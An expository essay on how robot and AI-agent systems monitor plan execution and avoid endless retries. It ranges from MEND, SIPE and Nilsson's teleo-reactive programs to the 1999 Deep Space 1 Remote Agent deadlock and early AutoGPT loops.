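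In one scenario, the robot has located a rock, opened its hand and started moving it around the rock when a motor in the arm reaches its limit, which means something is in the way. MEND starts with six possible reasons. It checked before the move that the hand was open and empty, which rules out two of them. The robot has picked up this rock before, so the rock isn't too large to grasp. The hand is already close to the rock, so it probably hasn't hit something else on the way.

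The remaining explanations are that the arm missed its target position or that the target position was wrong. MEND compares the hand's actual position with the planned one, along the line on which the fingers open and close. The two positions agree, so the recorded location of the rock must be wrong. That location came from the LOCATE action, which MEND lists as sometimes inaccurate. The remedy is to bring the hand near the rock, measure the rock's location relative to the hand and try again. If the two positions had differed, MEND would only have moved the hand again.

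If the hand follows the new plan and bumps into the rock again, MEND can't explain the failure, because the location now comes from the close-up measurement and MEND has no listed reason for that measurement to fail. It therefore abandons the plan and asks a person for help, which stops the repetition without counting attempts. A lasting fault in the arm would be harder to escape, because MEND would attribute each bump to an operational error, and the remedy for that is to move the hand again. Srinivas's scenarios include no limit on how often MEND may apply this remedy.

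The scenarios describe a second version of MEND that Srinivas had not fully implemented or connected to the robot, so they show how the analysis was meant to work but not how often it succeeded. Srinivas also acknowledged that MEND had no record of a plan's ultimate purpose, so it could not suggest collecting a similar rock if the first would not move. SIPE could have switched to another rock, but it had no way to find out what was wrong with the first.

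### Repair or a new plan?

SIPE keeps as much of the old plan as is reasonable, and Wilkins thought this increasingly important as tasks became more complex. Nebel and Koehler's finding that repairing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch seems to count against his view. According to Fritz, the finding holds even if the only change is one statement in either the goal or the starting state. Insisting on the smallest possible change to the old plan can even turn a problem that a planner could solve in polynomial time into an NP-complete one, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

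A repair program by Gerevini and Serina shows how this is compatible with large savings in practice. It cuts out a stretch of the plan around the fault and tries to plan a replacement. If there is none, it cuts out a longer stretch, and in the worst case it replaces the whole plan. The program has only a small problem to solve when the fault is local, but otherwise it has to plan from scratch after wasting time on the shorter stretches.

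The measured savings from repair need careful interpretation, partly because each figure compares a program with its own planner, and a slow planner makes repair look better. Kambhampati reported in 1990 that his program PRIAR repaired plans for stacking blocks between 30 and 98 per cent faster than it could make new ones. Nebel and Koehler objected that all his test problems belonged to a class that can be solved in polynomial time, and that none required putting a block aside temporarily. Hanks and Weld, whose own repair program saved less, argued that PRIAR was simply slow at planning from scratch.

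Besides speed, another reason to keep a plan is that other people may already have acted on it, for instance by arranging to meet the traveller at the car park. Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina made this case in *Plan Stability* (2006). They measured the difference between two plans by counting the actions that appear in one but not the other. In the airport example, the old plan is to drive to the car park and take the shuttle. Taking a taxi to the car park and keeping the shuttle removes one action and adds one, for a difference of two. Taking a taxi all the way removes two and adds one, for a difference of three, although the resulting plan is shorter. In their experiments, repair changed plans less than replanning did and could also be faster.

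Fritz doubted that keeping changes small should be an aim in itself. If changing a plan has drawbacks, he argued, the designer should include them in the model and look for the best plan overall. In the airport example, this would mean weighing the price of the longer taxi ride against the trouble of cancelling the meeting. This seems right when someone can estimate how serious the drawbacks are. When nobody can, counting changed actions is at least easy, though it gives a cancelled meeting the same weight as a different choice of screw.

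Neither repair nor replanning would have freed the soccer robot with the blown fuse, because its action descriptions were wrong. Cushing and Kambhampati proposed in 2005 that a system correct its faulty action descriptions before it replans, which SIPE does not do.

### Which differences matter

A monitor also has to determine whether the plan needs changing. The real world differs from the model in many ways, most of them harmless. In 1998, De Giacomo and colleagues proposed simulating the rest of the plan from the present state and ignoring the difference if the simulation succeeds. PLANEX and SIPE instead store the conditions that the plan depends on, which takes more memory but saves time during execution.

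A plan can pass such a test and still be the wrong one to follow. In an example that Fritz adapted, an agent has to fell a tree and carry it home, and her doctor has told her to rest whenever she is tired. The planner predicts that she will tire after three chops and schedules a rest there, but she is tired after two. She could still carry out every remaining action, but if she follows the plan she will chop while tired, and faint. A precondition check would miss the problem because the doctor's rule shaped the plan but is not a precondition of chopping. Fritz and his colleagues had dealt with such cases by writing the planner's assumption, here that she is not tired, into the plan before each chop. If the assumption is false when the agent reaches that point, she drops the plan and makes a new one.

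A change can also leave a plan workable but no longer the best. Suppose the traveller planned to take a taxi because the train was on strike, and the strike ends. The taxi plan doesn't depend on the strike, so a kernel check would not detect a problem. Fritz noted in 2005 that almost nobody had worked on detecting this kind of change. He and Sheila McIlraith addressed the problem in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution* (2007). Their method stores the conditions that made the plan better than its alternatives, along with those that make it work. It re-evaluates the choice of plan only if an unexpected change affects one of these conditions. In tests with simulated failures, this was much faster than replanning.

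A false condition, however, does not always require action. In 2000, Boutilier gave the example of a driver who hears about a traffic jam on a road he won't reach for several hours. The jam may well have cleared by then. Boutilier's method weighs the chance that a condition will still be false when the plan needs it against the value of the best alternative. It also accounts for the resources that checking uses and for sensor errors. A drawback is that someone has to supply all these probabilities and values.

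### Effects that nobody can see

Even when a monitor has identified the conditions that matter, it may be unable to observe them. MEND, for example, could not directly observe whether a rock was within grasp. The condition was false if the hand was far from the rock's recorded location, but it could also be false when the hand was near, because the recorded location could be wrong. When the hand was near, Srinivas therefore had MEND accept the condition as verified only if the touch sensors in the hand also responded. Otherwise MEND recorded the condition as unverified and the robot carried on, since the easiest test was to close the hand and see whether it held anything.

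When no sensor can report that a robot is in a bedroom, a monitor can check using general knowledge, such as the fact that bedrooms contain beds. *Monitoring the Execution of Robot Plans Using Semantic Knowledge* (Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2008) describes this approach. When an action should take the robot into a bedroom, the monitor infers what should be there and compares that with what the robot detects. An oven is evidence that the robot is in the wrong room. The absence of a bed is weaker evidence, because the bed may be out of view. A second version of the method uses probabilities to handle such uncertainty.

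A robot can also reason backwards, from what it sees to what must have happened. McIlraith showed in 1997 that finding a series of unseen events to explain an observation is the same kind of problem as planning, with the observation as the goal. In her version, the unseen events all come after the robot's own actions. Iwan later allowed them to come between those actions, and also allowed that an action might not have worked as expected. If a robot delivers a box and later finds the room empty, someone may have taken the box, in which case the robot should look for it. The robot may also never have let go of the box, in which case it should look at its gripper.

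## Reactive robot programs and the problem of endless retrying

SIPE and MEND both started from a finished plan and revised it when something went wrong. In the late 1980s, several researchers left more of the choice until the robot was acting. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) describes one such design, built from reactive action packages, or RAPs. Each package is a separate unit with its own goal and competes with other packages for the robot's attention. It contains several methods for one task and a test of whether the task is done. The RAP program picks a method that suits the situation, runs it and applies the test. If the task isn't done, the program chooses again based on the current situation, so execution monitoring and replanning are part of the same procedure.

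### Several ways to pick up a cup

*Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control* (Firby, 1993) uses the example of grasping a cup. The robot can wrap its hand around the cup, pinch the rim or take the handle. Each grasp needs a different hand shape and a different test of success. Touch sensors in the palm can confirm the first grasp, while the second needs sensors in the fingertips.

A robot with several methods can try another when one fails, but the program has to remember what it has already tried to avoid repetition. If it ruled out each grasp after one failure, it would give up after at most three attempts, but it might discard a grasp that would have worked the second time. If it never ruled anything out, it could cycle through the three grasps forever. A compromise is to allow a method again once the situation has changed, although someone has to decide which changes count, as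 with Shakey's model.

The robot would also have to notice the change. In Firby's 1993 design, the RAP program updates its memory when a task begins or ends, or when it receives a signal it is waiting for. Firby acknowledged that it would miss unexpected events that did not affect the current tasks. If somebody freed a cup that was stuck to the table while the robot was busy elsewhere, nothing in the robot's memory would show that the old grasp was worth another try.

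*Qualitative Vision and Action* (Firby and Swain, 1994) recounts that Firby first developed the RAP system on a simulated robot, where actions happened one at a time and each was a single, indivisible step. On a real robot, following a coloured object takes several control routines, which Firby called skills, running together for as long as needed. The RAP program turns on a group of skills and waits for a signal that they have succeeded or failed. If neither signal comes, that task stalls, waiting forever rather than looping.

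Firby therefore required each group to signal when it had reached its goal and when it was stuck, moving away from the goal, or failing dangerously. The RAP program could do some monitoring, but it ran much more slowly than the skills and could supervise them only loosely. A group also had to keep its goal satisfied after succeeding, for example by holding on to the cup until the next group took over. Firby thought this was the hardest part and called designing a useful set of such groups "a black art".

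A failure signal doesn't always mean the method was wrong. For example, two tasks may need the same arm, and under Firby's rules a package fails if it requests a skill that conflicts with one already running at the same or a higher priority. The grasp itself may be fine and could work as soon as the other task releases the arm. It would be a mistake either to rule out the grasp or to retry it every few milliseconds.

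### A triangle table that never stops checking

Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, designed programs that checked their conditions all the time. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes a program as an ordered list of rules:

*K*₁ → *a*₁
*K*₂ → *a*₂
…
*Kₘ* → *aₘ*

Each *K* is a condition and each *a* is an action. *K*₁ is the goal, and *a*₁ is to do nothing. The robot finds the first rule whose condition is true and carries out its action only while that rule remains the first with a true condition. "Teleo" refers to the goal and "reactive" to the response to changing circumstances.

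In one of Nilsson's examples, a simulated robot grabs a bar. The bar's midline is the line through its centre at a right angle to its length.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is grabbing the bar | Nothing |
| 2 | It is within reach of the bar's centre and facing the bar | Grab |
| 3 | It is on the midline and facing the bar | Move forward |
| 4 | It is on the midline | Rotate |
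| 5 | It is facing a suitable part of the midline | Move forward |
| 6 | Always true | Rotate |

A robot that starts far away and faces the wrong direction rotates under rule 6 until rule 5 applies. It then drives to the midline, turns towards the bar under rule 4, approaches it under rule 3 and grabs it under rule 2. If another robot pushes it off the midline on the way, rule 3 stops applying and the robot immediately returns to rule 5 or 6. If the push happens to leave the robot next to the bar and facing it, rule 2 applies and the robot skips the steps in between.

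The conditions correspond to the kernels of a triangle table, with the numbering reversed. PLANEX carried out the action for the highest-numbered true kernel, but it checked the kernels only between actions. Nilsson's experimental programs approximated continuous checking by moving the robot a very small distance and then rechecking the rules. This wastes computing time, because most of the conditions are irrelevant at any given moment.

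Such a program is guaranteed to reach its goal if it meets two requirements and there are no sensing or execution errors. The regression property requires that, for every rule after the first, carrying out the action while its condition holds normally makes a condition higher in the list true. Completeness requires that at least one condition is true in every situation. Nilsson called a program that meets both requirements universal. In such a program, some rule always applies and its action leads to a higher rule, so the robot must eventually reach the top of the finite list.

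Real robots make errors, so Nilsson extended the claim to cover them. He wrote that a universal program will still reach its goal as long as the environment does not "too often frustrate" the normal effects of its actions. He chose not to define "too often", although he thought a probabilistic analysis was possible. The program contains no test of whether the environment meets this condition.

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which give an action for every state from which the robot can reach the goal. Fritz objected that such a plan can grow as large as the set of possible states, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature in the model, so twenty features give more than a million states. Even with all those states covered, the robot can repeat a failed action, just as a planner with an unchanged model can, because the plan assigns one action to each state.

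### How a teleo-reactive program gets stuck

Suppose someone has bolted the bar to the floor so that the gripper can't close on it. Once the robot reaches the bar, rule 2 remains the first rule whose condition is true, so the robot keeps trying to grab it. Like PLANEX, the program doesn't count attempts. Checking the conditions continuously makes no difference, because they are the same at every check.

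Failure can also make the robot cycle through several rules, in a loop much like the one PLANEX could enter with a bolted box. If the gripper pushes a loose bar slightly out of reach each time it closes, the robot alternates between rule 3, which moves it forward, and rule 2, which pushes the bar away again.

Nilsson warned that a condition stricter than necessary can cause similar trouble, because an action can make its own condition false before it has finished. If rule 3 required the robot to face the bar exactly, a slight drift to one side would stop the forward movement and start a rotation. After a tiny correction, the robot would move forward and drift again. Nilsson assumed some hysteresis in the bar example, meaning that a condition changes only once the robot is clearly past the threshold, which reduces this switching back and forth. He noted that conditions are never too strict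 in this way in a program with the regression property.

Other agents can also keep a correct program busy forever. Nilsson's robots become active again whenever something undoes their goal, so if one robot's goal is to join two bars and another's is to separate them, neither will ever finish. Nilsson recognised that any proof that a program works would need assumptions about the environment, because some environments could prevent an agent from ever succeeding.

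Persistence can also hide faults. Nilsson found that his programs were hard to debug because they sometimes worked rather well despite remaining errors. A robot that fails twice and then succeeds looks successful if nobody counts the failures. Recording how often each rule leaves the robot further from its goal could expose such a fault before it caused an endless cycle, even if the program never used the record to choose an action.

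### Ten minutes to reach the target

A robot can also get trapped when none of its parts has failed. Froduald Kabanza and Khaled Ben Lamine demonstrated this in *Specifying Failure and Progress Conditions in a Behavior-Based Robot Programming System*, in the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Cognitive Robotics Workshop* (Doherty, Lakemeyer and del Pobil, 2004). They reproduced an experiment by W. L. Xu using the standard routines of SAPHIRA, a programming system for mobile robots. One routine steered the robot towards a target and another away from obstacles. A U-shaped obstacle stood between the robot and the target, with its open side towards the robot.

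The robot drove into the U and turned right at the far wall to avoid it. In the corner it turned left, towards the target, met the wall again and turned until it faced away from the target. With nothing in front of it, the robot was steered only by the target-seeking routine, which brought it back to the wall. This time it turned left and did the same in the other corner, and it kept oscillating between the two. The avoidance routine prevented collisions and the target-seeking routine turned the robot towards the target, so a check on either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

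To detect such cases, Kabanza and Ben Lamine used linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. It adds operators such as *A* for "always" and *N* for "in the next state" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The programmer writes a condition that describes either a normal run or a failure. A separate process checks the condition in the background and starts a recovery procedure if it detects a failure, so the programmer doesn't have to change the steering routines. For the U-shaped obstacle, the failure condition describes a robot that repeatedly changes direction abruptly and then heads away from the target.

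They also proposed adding a clock to such conditions:

*A*(nearTarget ∨ clock < 600)

The clock starts at zero and counts seconds. The condition requires that, at every moment, either the robot is near its target or fewer than 600 seconds have passed. Kabanza and Ben Lamine considered this feasible but did not report building it.

The monitor can check the formula without storing the robot's history. At each step it evaluates the formula against the current state and keeps only what remains to be checked. After ten seconds, "clock < 600" is true, so the current state satisfies the part in brackets and the monitor carries the same formula forward. If the robot is still far from its target after 600 seconds, both conditions in the brackets are false. The whole formula is then false whatever happens later, so the monitor can raise the alarm.

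Taken literally, the formula requires the robot to be near its target at 600 seconds and to stay there. A robot that delivered a parcel after 400 seconds and then left would set off the alarm at 600. To avoid this, the program would have to drop the condition once the robot arrived, or use a condition that is met if the robot has ever been near the target.

The deadline doesn't depend on what has gone wrong, so it would also detect a flat battery or a locked door. But a robot trapped after thirty seconds would keep oscillating for another nine and a half minutes. The condition about abrupt turns could fire much sooner, but only for traps that produce those turns. A progress check based on the remaining distance would fall between the two in speed, since it could require the robot to get a metre closer every minute.

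That progress check would, however, interfere with the recovery. Xu's method gives the robot a temporary target in the opposite direction. The robot then follows one side of the U until it finds an opening, at which point the program restores the original target. Meanwhile, the robot has to move away from the original target, so the monitor would have to suspend the distance test or measure progress towards the opening instead. Even then, a more complicated obstacle could easily trap the robot again, as Kabanza and Ben Lamine note.

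### When a plan may contain a loop

A planner can also include a retry in the plan deliberately. Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Pistore, Marco Roveri and Paolo Traverso (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, studied plans whose actions can have more than one outcome. They distinguished three levels of assurance:

- A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
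- A strong plan reaches the goal in every possible run, within a limited number of steps.
- A strong cyclic plan may contain loops, but the robot can still reach the goal from every state that the plan could lead it into.

The plan "while the cup is not in the hand, grasp it" is strong cyclic in a model where a grasp either picks up the cup or leaves it on the table, because the robot can still succeed after a failed grasp. It isn't strong, because the grasp could keep failing. If a grasp can also knock the cup off the table and break it, the plan is only weak, because no action leads from the broken cup to the goal.

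A strong cyclic plan reaches the goal if its outcomes are fair. Fairness means that if the robot keeps trying an action in the same state, each of the action's possible outcomes eventually occurs. In the paper's terms, an endless run of failed grasps is unfair, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Fairness is a precise form of one version of Nilsson's proviso about frustrated actions. The lecture example of the chair that needs another coat of paint also depends on this assumption.

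If each grasp has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This approaches 1 as *n* grows, if *p* is greater than zero. But fairness puts no limit on how long success will take. If *p* is one in a thousand, the first hundred attempts will all fail about 90 per cent of the time.

The planner also considers only the outcomes in its model. If someone has glued the cup to the table, the model still includes a successful grasp, so the planner classifies the plan as strong cyclic. A monitor that checked each result against the model would find no discrepancy, because "the cup is still on the table" is one of the permitted results. The robot could never prove the fairness assumption false either, since any finite number of failures is compatible with success on the next attempt. To decide when to stop, it needs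 to know how likely the failures were.

### How many attempts?

Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the cup is free and that each grasp works half the time. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is glued down, in which case no grasp can work. These figures are invented, and the reasoning is the same as for the flaky test. Before the first attempt, the odds that the cup is glued are 1 to 19. A failure is certain if the cup is glued but only half as likely if it is free, so each failure doubles the odds. After *n* failures they are 2ⁿ to 19, which gives:

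*P*(glued after *n* failures) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 19)

| Failures so far | Chance that the cup is glued | Chance that the next grasp works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 41% |
| 4 | 46% | 27% |
| 6 | 77% | 11% |
| 7 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.9% |

After five failures, the cup is more likely glued than not. The best limit on retries also depends on what else the robot could do, so five may not be the right number.

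Suppose each grasp takes ten seconds, and the robot can instead fetch a person, who always solves the problem, in two minutes. Another grasp uses ten seconds and saves two minutes if it works, so it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 10/120, or about 8.3 per cent. The chance is 11 per cent after six failures and 6.5 per cent after seven, so the robot should make at most seven attempts. The limit would be four if help took thirty seconds and twelve if it took an hour.

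Any such limit will sometimes stop a robot that would have succeeded. When the cup is free, the chance of seven failures in a row is 1 in 128, so a robot with a limit of seven will fetch help unnecessarily that often.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the camera places the cup two centimetres too far left, the same grasp may miss every time even though the cup isn't stuck. The run of failures looks the same as it would with a glued cup, but the robot should look again instead of fetching help. Trying another of Firby's grasps could help narrow down the cause, because a worn fingertip might spoil the rim grasp but not the handle grasp. If all three grasps fail, a shared cause, such as glue or a wrong location, becomes more likely.

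### What a failure report can add

A monitor that reports the kind of failure can help the robot choose what to do next. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot with a separate monitor for each high-level action. The monitor for travelling to an office can report success, stalled motors, an obstacle, a closed door, an interruption or a timeout. If a door is closed, the robot can take another route or try again later. A timeout shows only that the trip has taken too long, so the robot's planning program checks the assumptions behind the action in a fixed order of preference to find the one most likely to have failed.

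Fichtner and colleagues also timestamped each observation of something that could change, and the robot forgot the observation once it was too old. A robot that has found a door closed shouldn't retry the door immediately, but it shouldn't avoid it for the rest of the day either. When the observation expires, the planner can consider that route again. It is easier to choose an expiry time for a closed door than for a glued cup, because people open doors many times a day.

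Robot programs today often use fixed retry limits. Many are written as behaviour trees, in which each node runs an action or controls other nodes, and reports whether it has succeeded, has failed or is still running. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used open-source library, the RetryUntilSuccessful node reruns the node below it after a failure, up to a number of attempts set by the programmer. Setting this number to −1 removes the limit.

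Retry limits at different levels multiply. If a tree allows three attempts at a delivery, each delivery allows three attempts to fetch the cup, and each fetch allows three grasps, the robot may try to grasp a glued cup 27 times before the task fails. To prevent this, the programmer can put a deadline on the whole task or have the grasping node report that the cup is immovable, so that the nodes above it do not retry.

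## The Remote Agent's stall aboard Deep Space 1, 1999

A retry limit works only while the program that counts the attempts is still running. In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent was controlling Deep Space 1, a spacecraft NASA had launched the previous October to test new technology. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the Remote Agent, which had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. Within a day the executive stopped partway through a plan, and people on the ground had to find out why.

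### Three programs and what each one checked

Controllers gave the Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of the detailed, timed commands they usually sent a spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the agent's three parts turned those goals into commands.

The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a schedule of activities with flexible start and end times. It ensured that the schedule obeyed the rules in its model, for example that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting. It did not follow the plan's progress afterwards.

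The executive broke each activity into commands for the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. If an activity needed the camera to stay on, the executive "locked" that condition and kept checking its locks against a database of what was currently true. If the camera went off, the executive interrupted the tasks that depended on it and tried to turn it on again.

The diagnosis program, Livingstone, received a copy of each command and predicted roughly what the sensors should show next. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them, then for the easiest way to recover. It could conclude that a sensor had failed and the device it measured was still working.

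The executive tried Livingstone's repairs first, while the plan continued. If they all failed, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and asked the planner for a new plan that took the fault into account. The soccer robot with the blown fuse had replanned without information about its fault. When controllers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, the Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on.

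### The missing shutdown command

The team had planned to start with a 12-hour trial, but a spacecraft fault on 6 May delayed the experiment and left only one week for it, so they went straight to a two-day run. Confirmation that it had started reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May.

The planner immediately caused some worry because its search differed from the one in ground tests. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces this to a file of target asteroids that differed from the copy on the ground. The planner was solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct. The Remote Agent then dealt with the simulated camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

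At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to shut down. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) carried a JPL statement that some parts of the Remote Agent were still running, but the part that issued commands was not.

The spacecraft's telemetry included a message for each significant event in the plan and the messages between the Remote Agent's parts. From these the team could tell that the program had stopped carrying out the plan, but had not crashed, abandoned the plan or merely failed to send one command. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, so the team used them to collect more information before ending the run. Each exchange took about 14 minutes, according to Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. Cook (2012), in *Debugging code running 100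 million miles away*, quotes a participant who found it invaluable to have an interactive prompt on the spacecraft for Lisp, the Remote Agent's programming language. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause.

### Two tasks waiting for each other

The executive ran several tasks at once by switching the processor between them. Two of these tasks took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give a simplified version of the faulty code. Every signal to the first task increased a shared count, and the task kept its own record of the count when it last looked. It then repeated these steps:

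1. Compare the shared count with the recorded one.
2. If they are equal, sleep until the next signal arrives.
3. Record the new count.
4. Send a signal to the second task.

The task compared the counts so that it wouldn't sleep through a signal that had arrived while it was busy. But a signal could still arrive between the comparison and the sleep. Suppose the first task finds the counts equal, but the processor switches to the second task before the first falls asleep. The second task sends its signal, which increases the count but wakes no task, and then sleeps until it gets a reply. When the first task resumes, it doesn't compare the counts again, so it goes to sleep too.

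Each task is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, which is a deadlock. The cause is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which task reaches a certain point first. The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to a competing task. Here it would have to cover both the comparison and the start of the sleep.

In the simplified code, a time limit on the sleep would also have ended the stall. The first task would have woken after, say, a minute, found that the count had changed, and sent its signal.

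### Why the onboard checks missed it

Livingstone had no fault to detect because the engine had received a command to thrust and was thrusting, so its sensor readings matched the predictions. A check on the effects of the shutdown would never have run, because the executive never issued the shutdown command.

The executive could track deadlines, and it was supposed to respond to a missed one by entering standby and requesting a new plan. But it had to take those steps itself, and its plan execution was blocked. The planner was available throughout but made a new plan only when the executive requested one.

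The Remote Agent also sent heartbeats, regular messages showing that its components were running. Most of the program was running, so the telemetry looked healthy, although a heartbeat from one task does not show that another is making progress. The flight software had its own fault protection, which could shut down the Remote Agent, but the spacecraft was healthy, so there was no hardware fault to trigger it.

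The team had a suitable progress check on the ground, a display called ExecView that showed each activity in the plan as future, running, completed or overdue. But it was designed for debugging and could not handle missing telemetry, so during the flight it showed some activities in the wrong state.

A similar check could have run on the spacecraft. The flight software included a small program, the RAX manager, that passed messages between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft and could stop the Remote Agent. If the manager had also stored each activity's latest acceptable end time, it could have raised an alarm when the engine shutdown was overdue. It would have needed only the plan's times, reports of completed activities and its own clock, much like the background process that checks a mobile robot's progress conditions.

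A timeout between commands would have been less useful, because a healthy executive may have little to send during hours of thrusting. A short timeout would cause false alarms, and a long one would delay detection.

A monitor must run outside whatever has stopped. Another task in the same program could have detected this deadlock, as long as it had its own timer and did not wait for either of the stuck tasks. If the whole Remote Agent had frozen, the alarm would have had to come from the flight software or from Earth.

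An overdue shutdown would not have revealed the race condition, but no one needed to know the cause to respond. The RAX manager could have stopped the Remote Agent and left the flight software in control. Restarting the Remote Agent might even have let it continue, because the deadlock required unusual timing that probably would not have recurred right away.

### Finishing the experiment

By the time of the stall, the Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives. The team wrote a fix for the fault and designed a six-hour run to cover the rest, then tested both overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the new run but decided not to send the fix, because it needed more testing.

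The team also thought, from experience in ground tests, that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. This evidence was weak, because the same tests had given no warning of the first deadlock. In flight, the problem had become apparent after about 20 hours. If such deadlocks happened at random, on average once every 20 hours, the chance of another within six hours would be about 26 per cent. One deadlock is far too little evidence to establish that rate, but it was a good reason to have a fallback. The team prepared one that would have achieved most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock had recurred.

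On Friday the Remote Agent faced three simulated faults. According to Rayman, it reactivated a failed electronics unit, traced a faulty reading to a broken sensor, and changed how it steered when a thruster was stuck closed.

A real fault then occurred as the ion engine was starting. The message confirming one of the preparatory steps never reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state was wrong. This time the executive kept running, sent the engine no further commands, and went on with the rest of the plan. Bernard and colleagues note that sending such status messages periodically, instead of once, could have prevented the problem. On Tuesday, too, it would have helped if the first task had checked the count again after missing a signal.

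The engine did not thrust on Friday, but NASA still counted all the objectives as met because the Remote Agent had operated the engine earlier in the week. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, and did not require two days of uninterrupted control.

### Model checking before and after the flight

Ron Garret, who worked on the executive, said in the podcast episode *LISP in Space* that the executive's special programming language was meant to prevent deadlocks. He recalled a formal proof that the language worked as intended and extensive ground tests that found no problem.

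In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues did a formal analysis of only the part of the executive that handled locks. They used SPIN, a model checker that explores every order in which a simplified program's tasks can take turns running. Reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about another week. They found five errors. Four arose from unexpected switching between tasks, and the fifth only made some code run twice.

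One of the four errors had the same form as the later flight error. It was in the executive's own monitor, the task that compared locks with the database. If a device failed between this task's check for new events and its going to sleep, the task would miss the failure and sleep until something else changed in the locks or the database. In flight, two tasks were each waiting for the other, so no such change occurred to wake either of them.

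Havelund and colleagues had suggested a critical section to correct the 1997 error. The code that failed in flight had not been written when they did that analysis. They were also evaluating the method, and had neither been asked to check the whole executive nor had the resources to do so.

Ground testing had concentrated on the Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft more than on the underlying code. Even so, the two tasks had gone through thousands of races on the ground without a deadlock. If each race had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deadlock, 3,000 successes in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Such a record is reassuring about the flight only if the tasks take their turns in the same way there. Their timing depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, which Havelund and colleagues give as the reason the error appeared in space and not in the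 tests.

After the stall, the Remote Agent team challenged Havelund's group to find the error and gave them the code on Friday. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these to colleagues without saying where they thought the error was. The colleagues wrote a simplified version in Java, which took about two hours once the group had focused on the suspect fragment. A tool called Java PathFinder translated this version for SPIN, which had found the deadlock by Sunday morning.

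Those two hours are not directly comparable with the 12 person-weeks in 1997, because the group now knew there was an error to find, and members of both teams noticed that the code resembled the earlier mistake. SPIN produced a sequence of steps that led to the deadlock, which confirmed their suspicion. A coding rule based on the 1997 error, requiring a critical section wherever a task checks for new events before sleeping, would have applied to the later code too.

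## AutoGPT in 2023

AutoGPT gave a language model most of the work that the Remote Agent had divided among three programs. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023. The project, which publishes its code under the name Significant Gravitas, described AutoGPT in *Auto-GPT* as an experiment in letting the language model GPT-4 pursue whatever goal the user set. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* reports that within weeks AutoGPT had more stars than the Python programming language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

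### One command at a time

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT put these into a prompt with lists of constraints, commands and resources. The prompt also included instructions on how the model should judge its own performance and format its reply. The commands included searching Google, opening a web page, writing a file, running Python code, starting another agent and doing nothing (do_nothing).

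Abid's *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT* preserves a copy of the code from that spring. Each prompt began with the instructions, continued with memories and recent history, and ended with a request to choose the next command. The request came last because, according to a comment in the code, the material in the middle can distract the model and make it forget that its job is to find the next task.

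The model's reply had separate fields for thoughts, reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a single command. The user could approve the command, approve several in advance, type feedback or quit. In continuous mode, the program ran every command without approval, up to an optional limit. After each command, the program added the result to the history and saved the reply, the result and any feedback in a separate memory.

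AutoGPT displayed the plan but ran only the command in the model's reply. At the next step, the model wrote a new plan. The old one might still be in the prompt as part of the history, but no code compared the two or recorded which steps the agent had finished. An agent could therefore abandon a plan halfway through without the program detecting it.

The cycle also did not test whether the agent had reached a goal. It continued until the model's output marked the work as done, the user stepped in, or the run hit a limit.

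### Reports from users

*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) describes several attempts to use the agent in April 2023. Corin first asked it to help with investments. It searched for market news and then for the best-performing stocks, and downloaded an article from Forbes. It then kept trying to download the same article, even when he told it to look for mutual funds instead.

Corin started again with the same goals. The agent wrote a five-step plan that began with analysing the portfolio, then chose do_nothing. When he asked it to find shares worth buying, it repeated the five steps word for word and chose do_nothing again. This run was a stall rather than a loop like the first, but a monitor that only counted commands would have recorded the agent as active.

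Simpler tasks also went badly. When asked for a healthy recipe, the agent opened a suitable page on a cooking site and used a command to extract an answer from it. The command returned a message that the text had no information on "finding a simple and healthy recipe". The agent tried the site a few more times, then recommended a soup with a link that didn't work.

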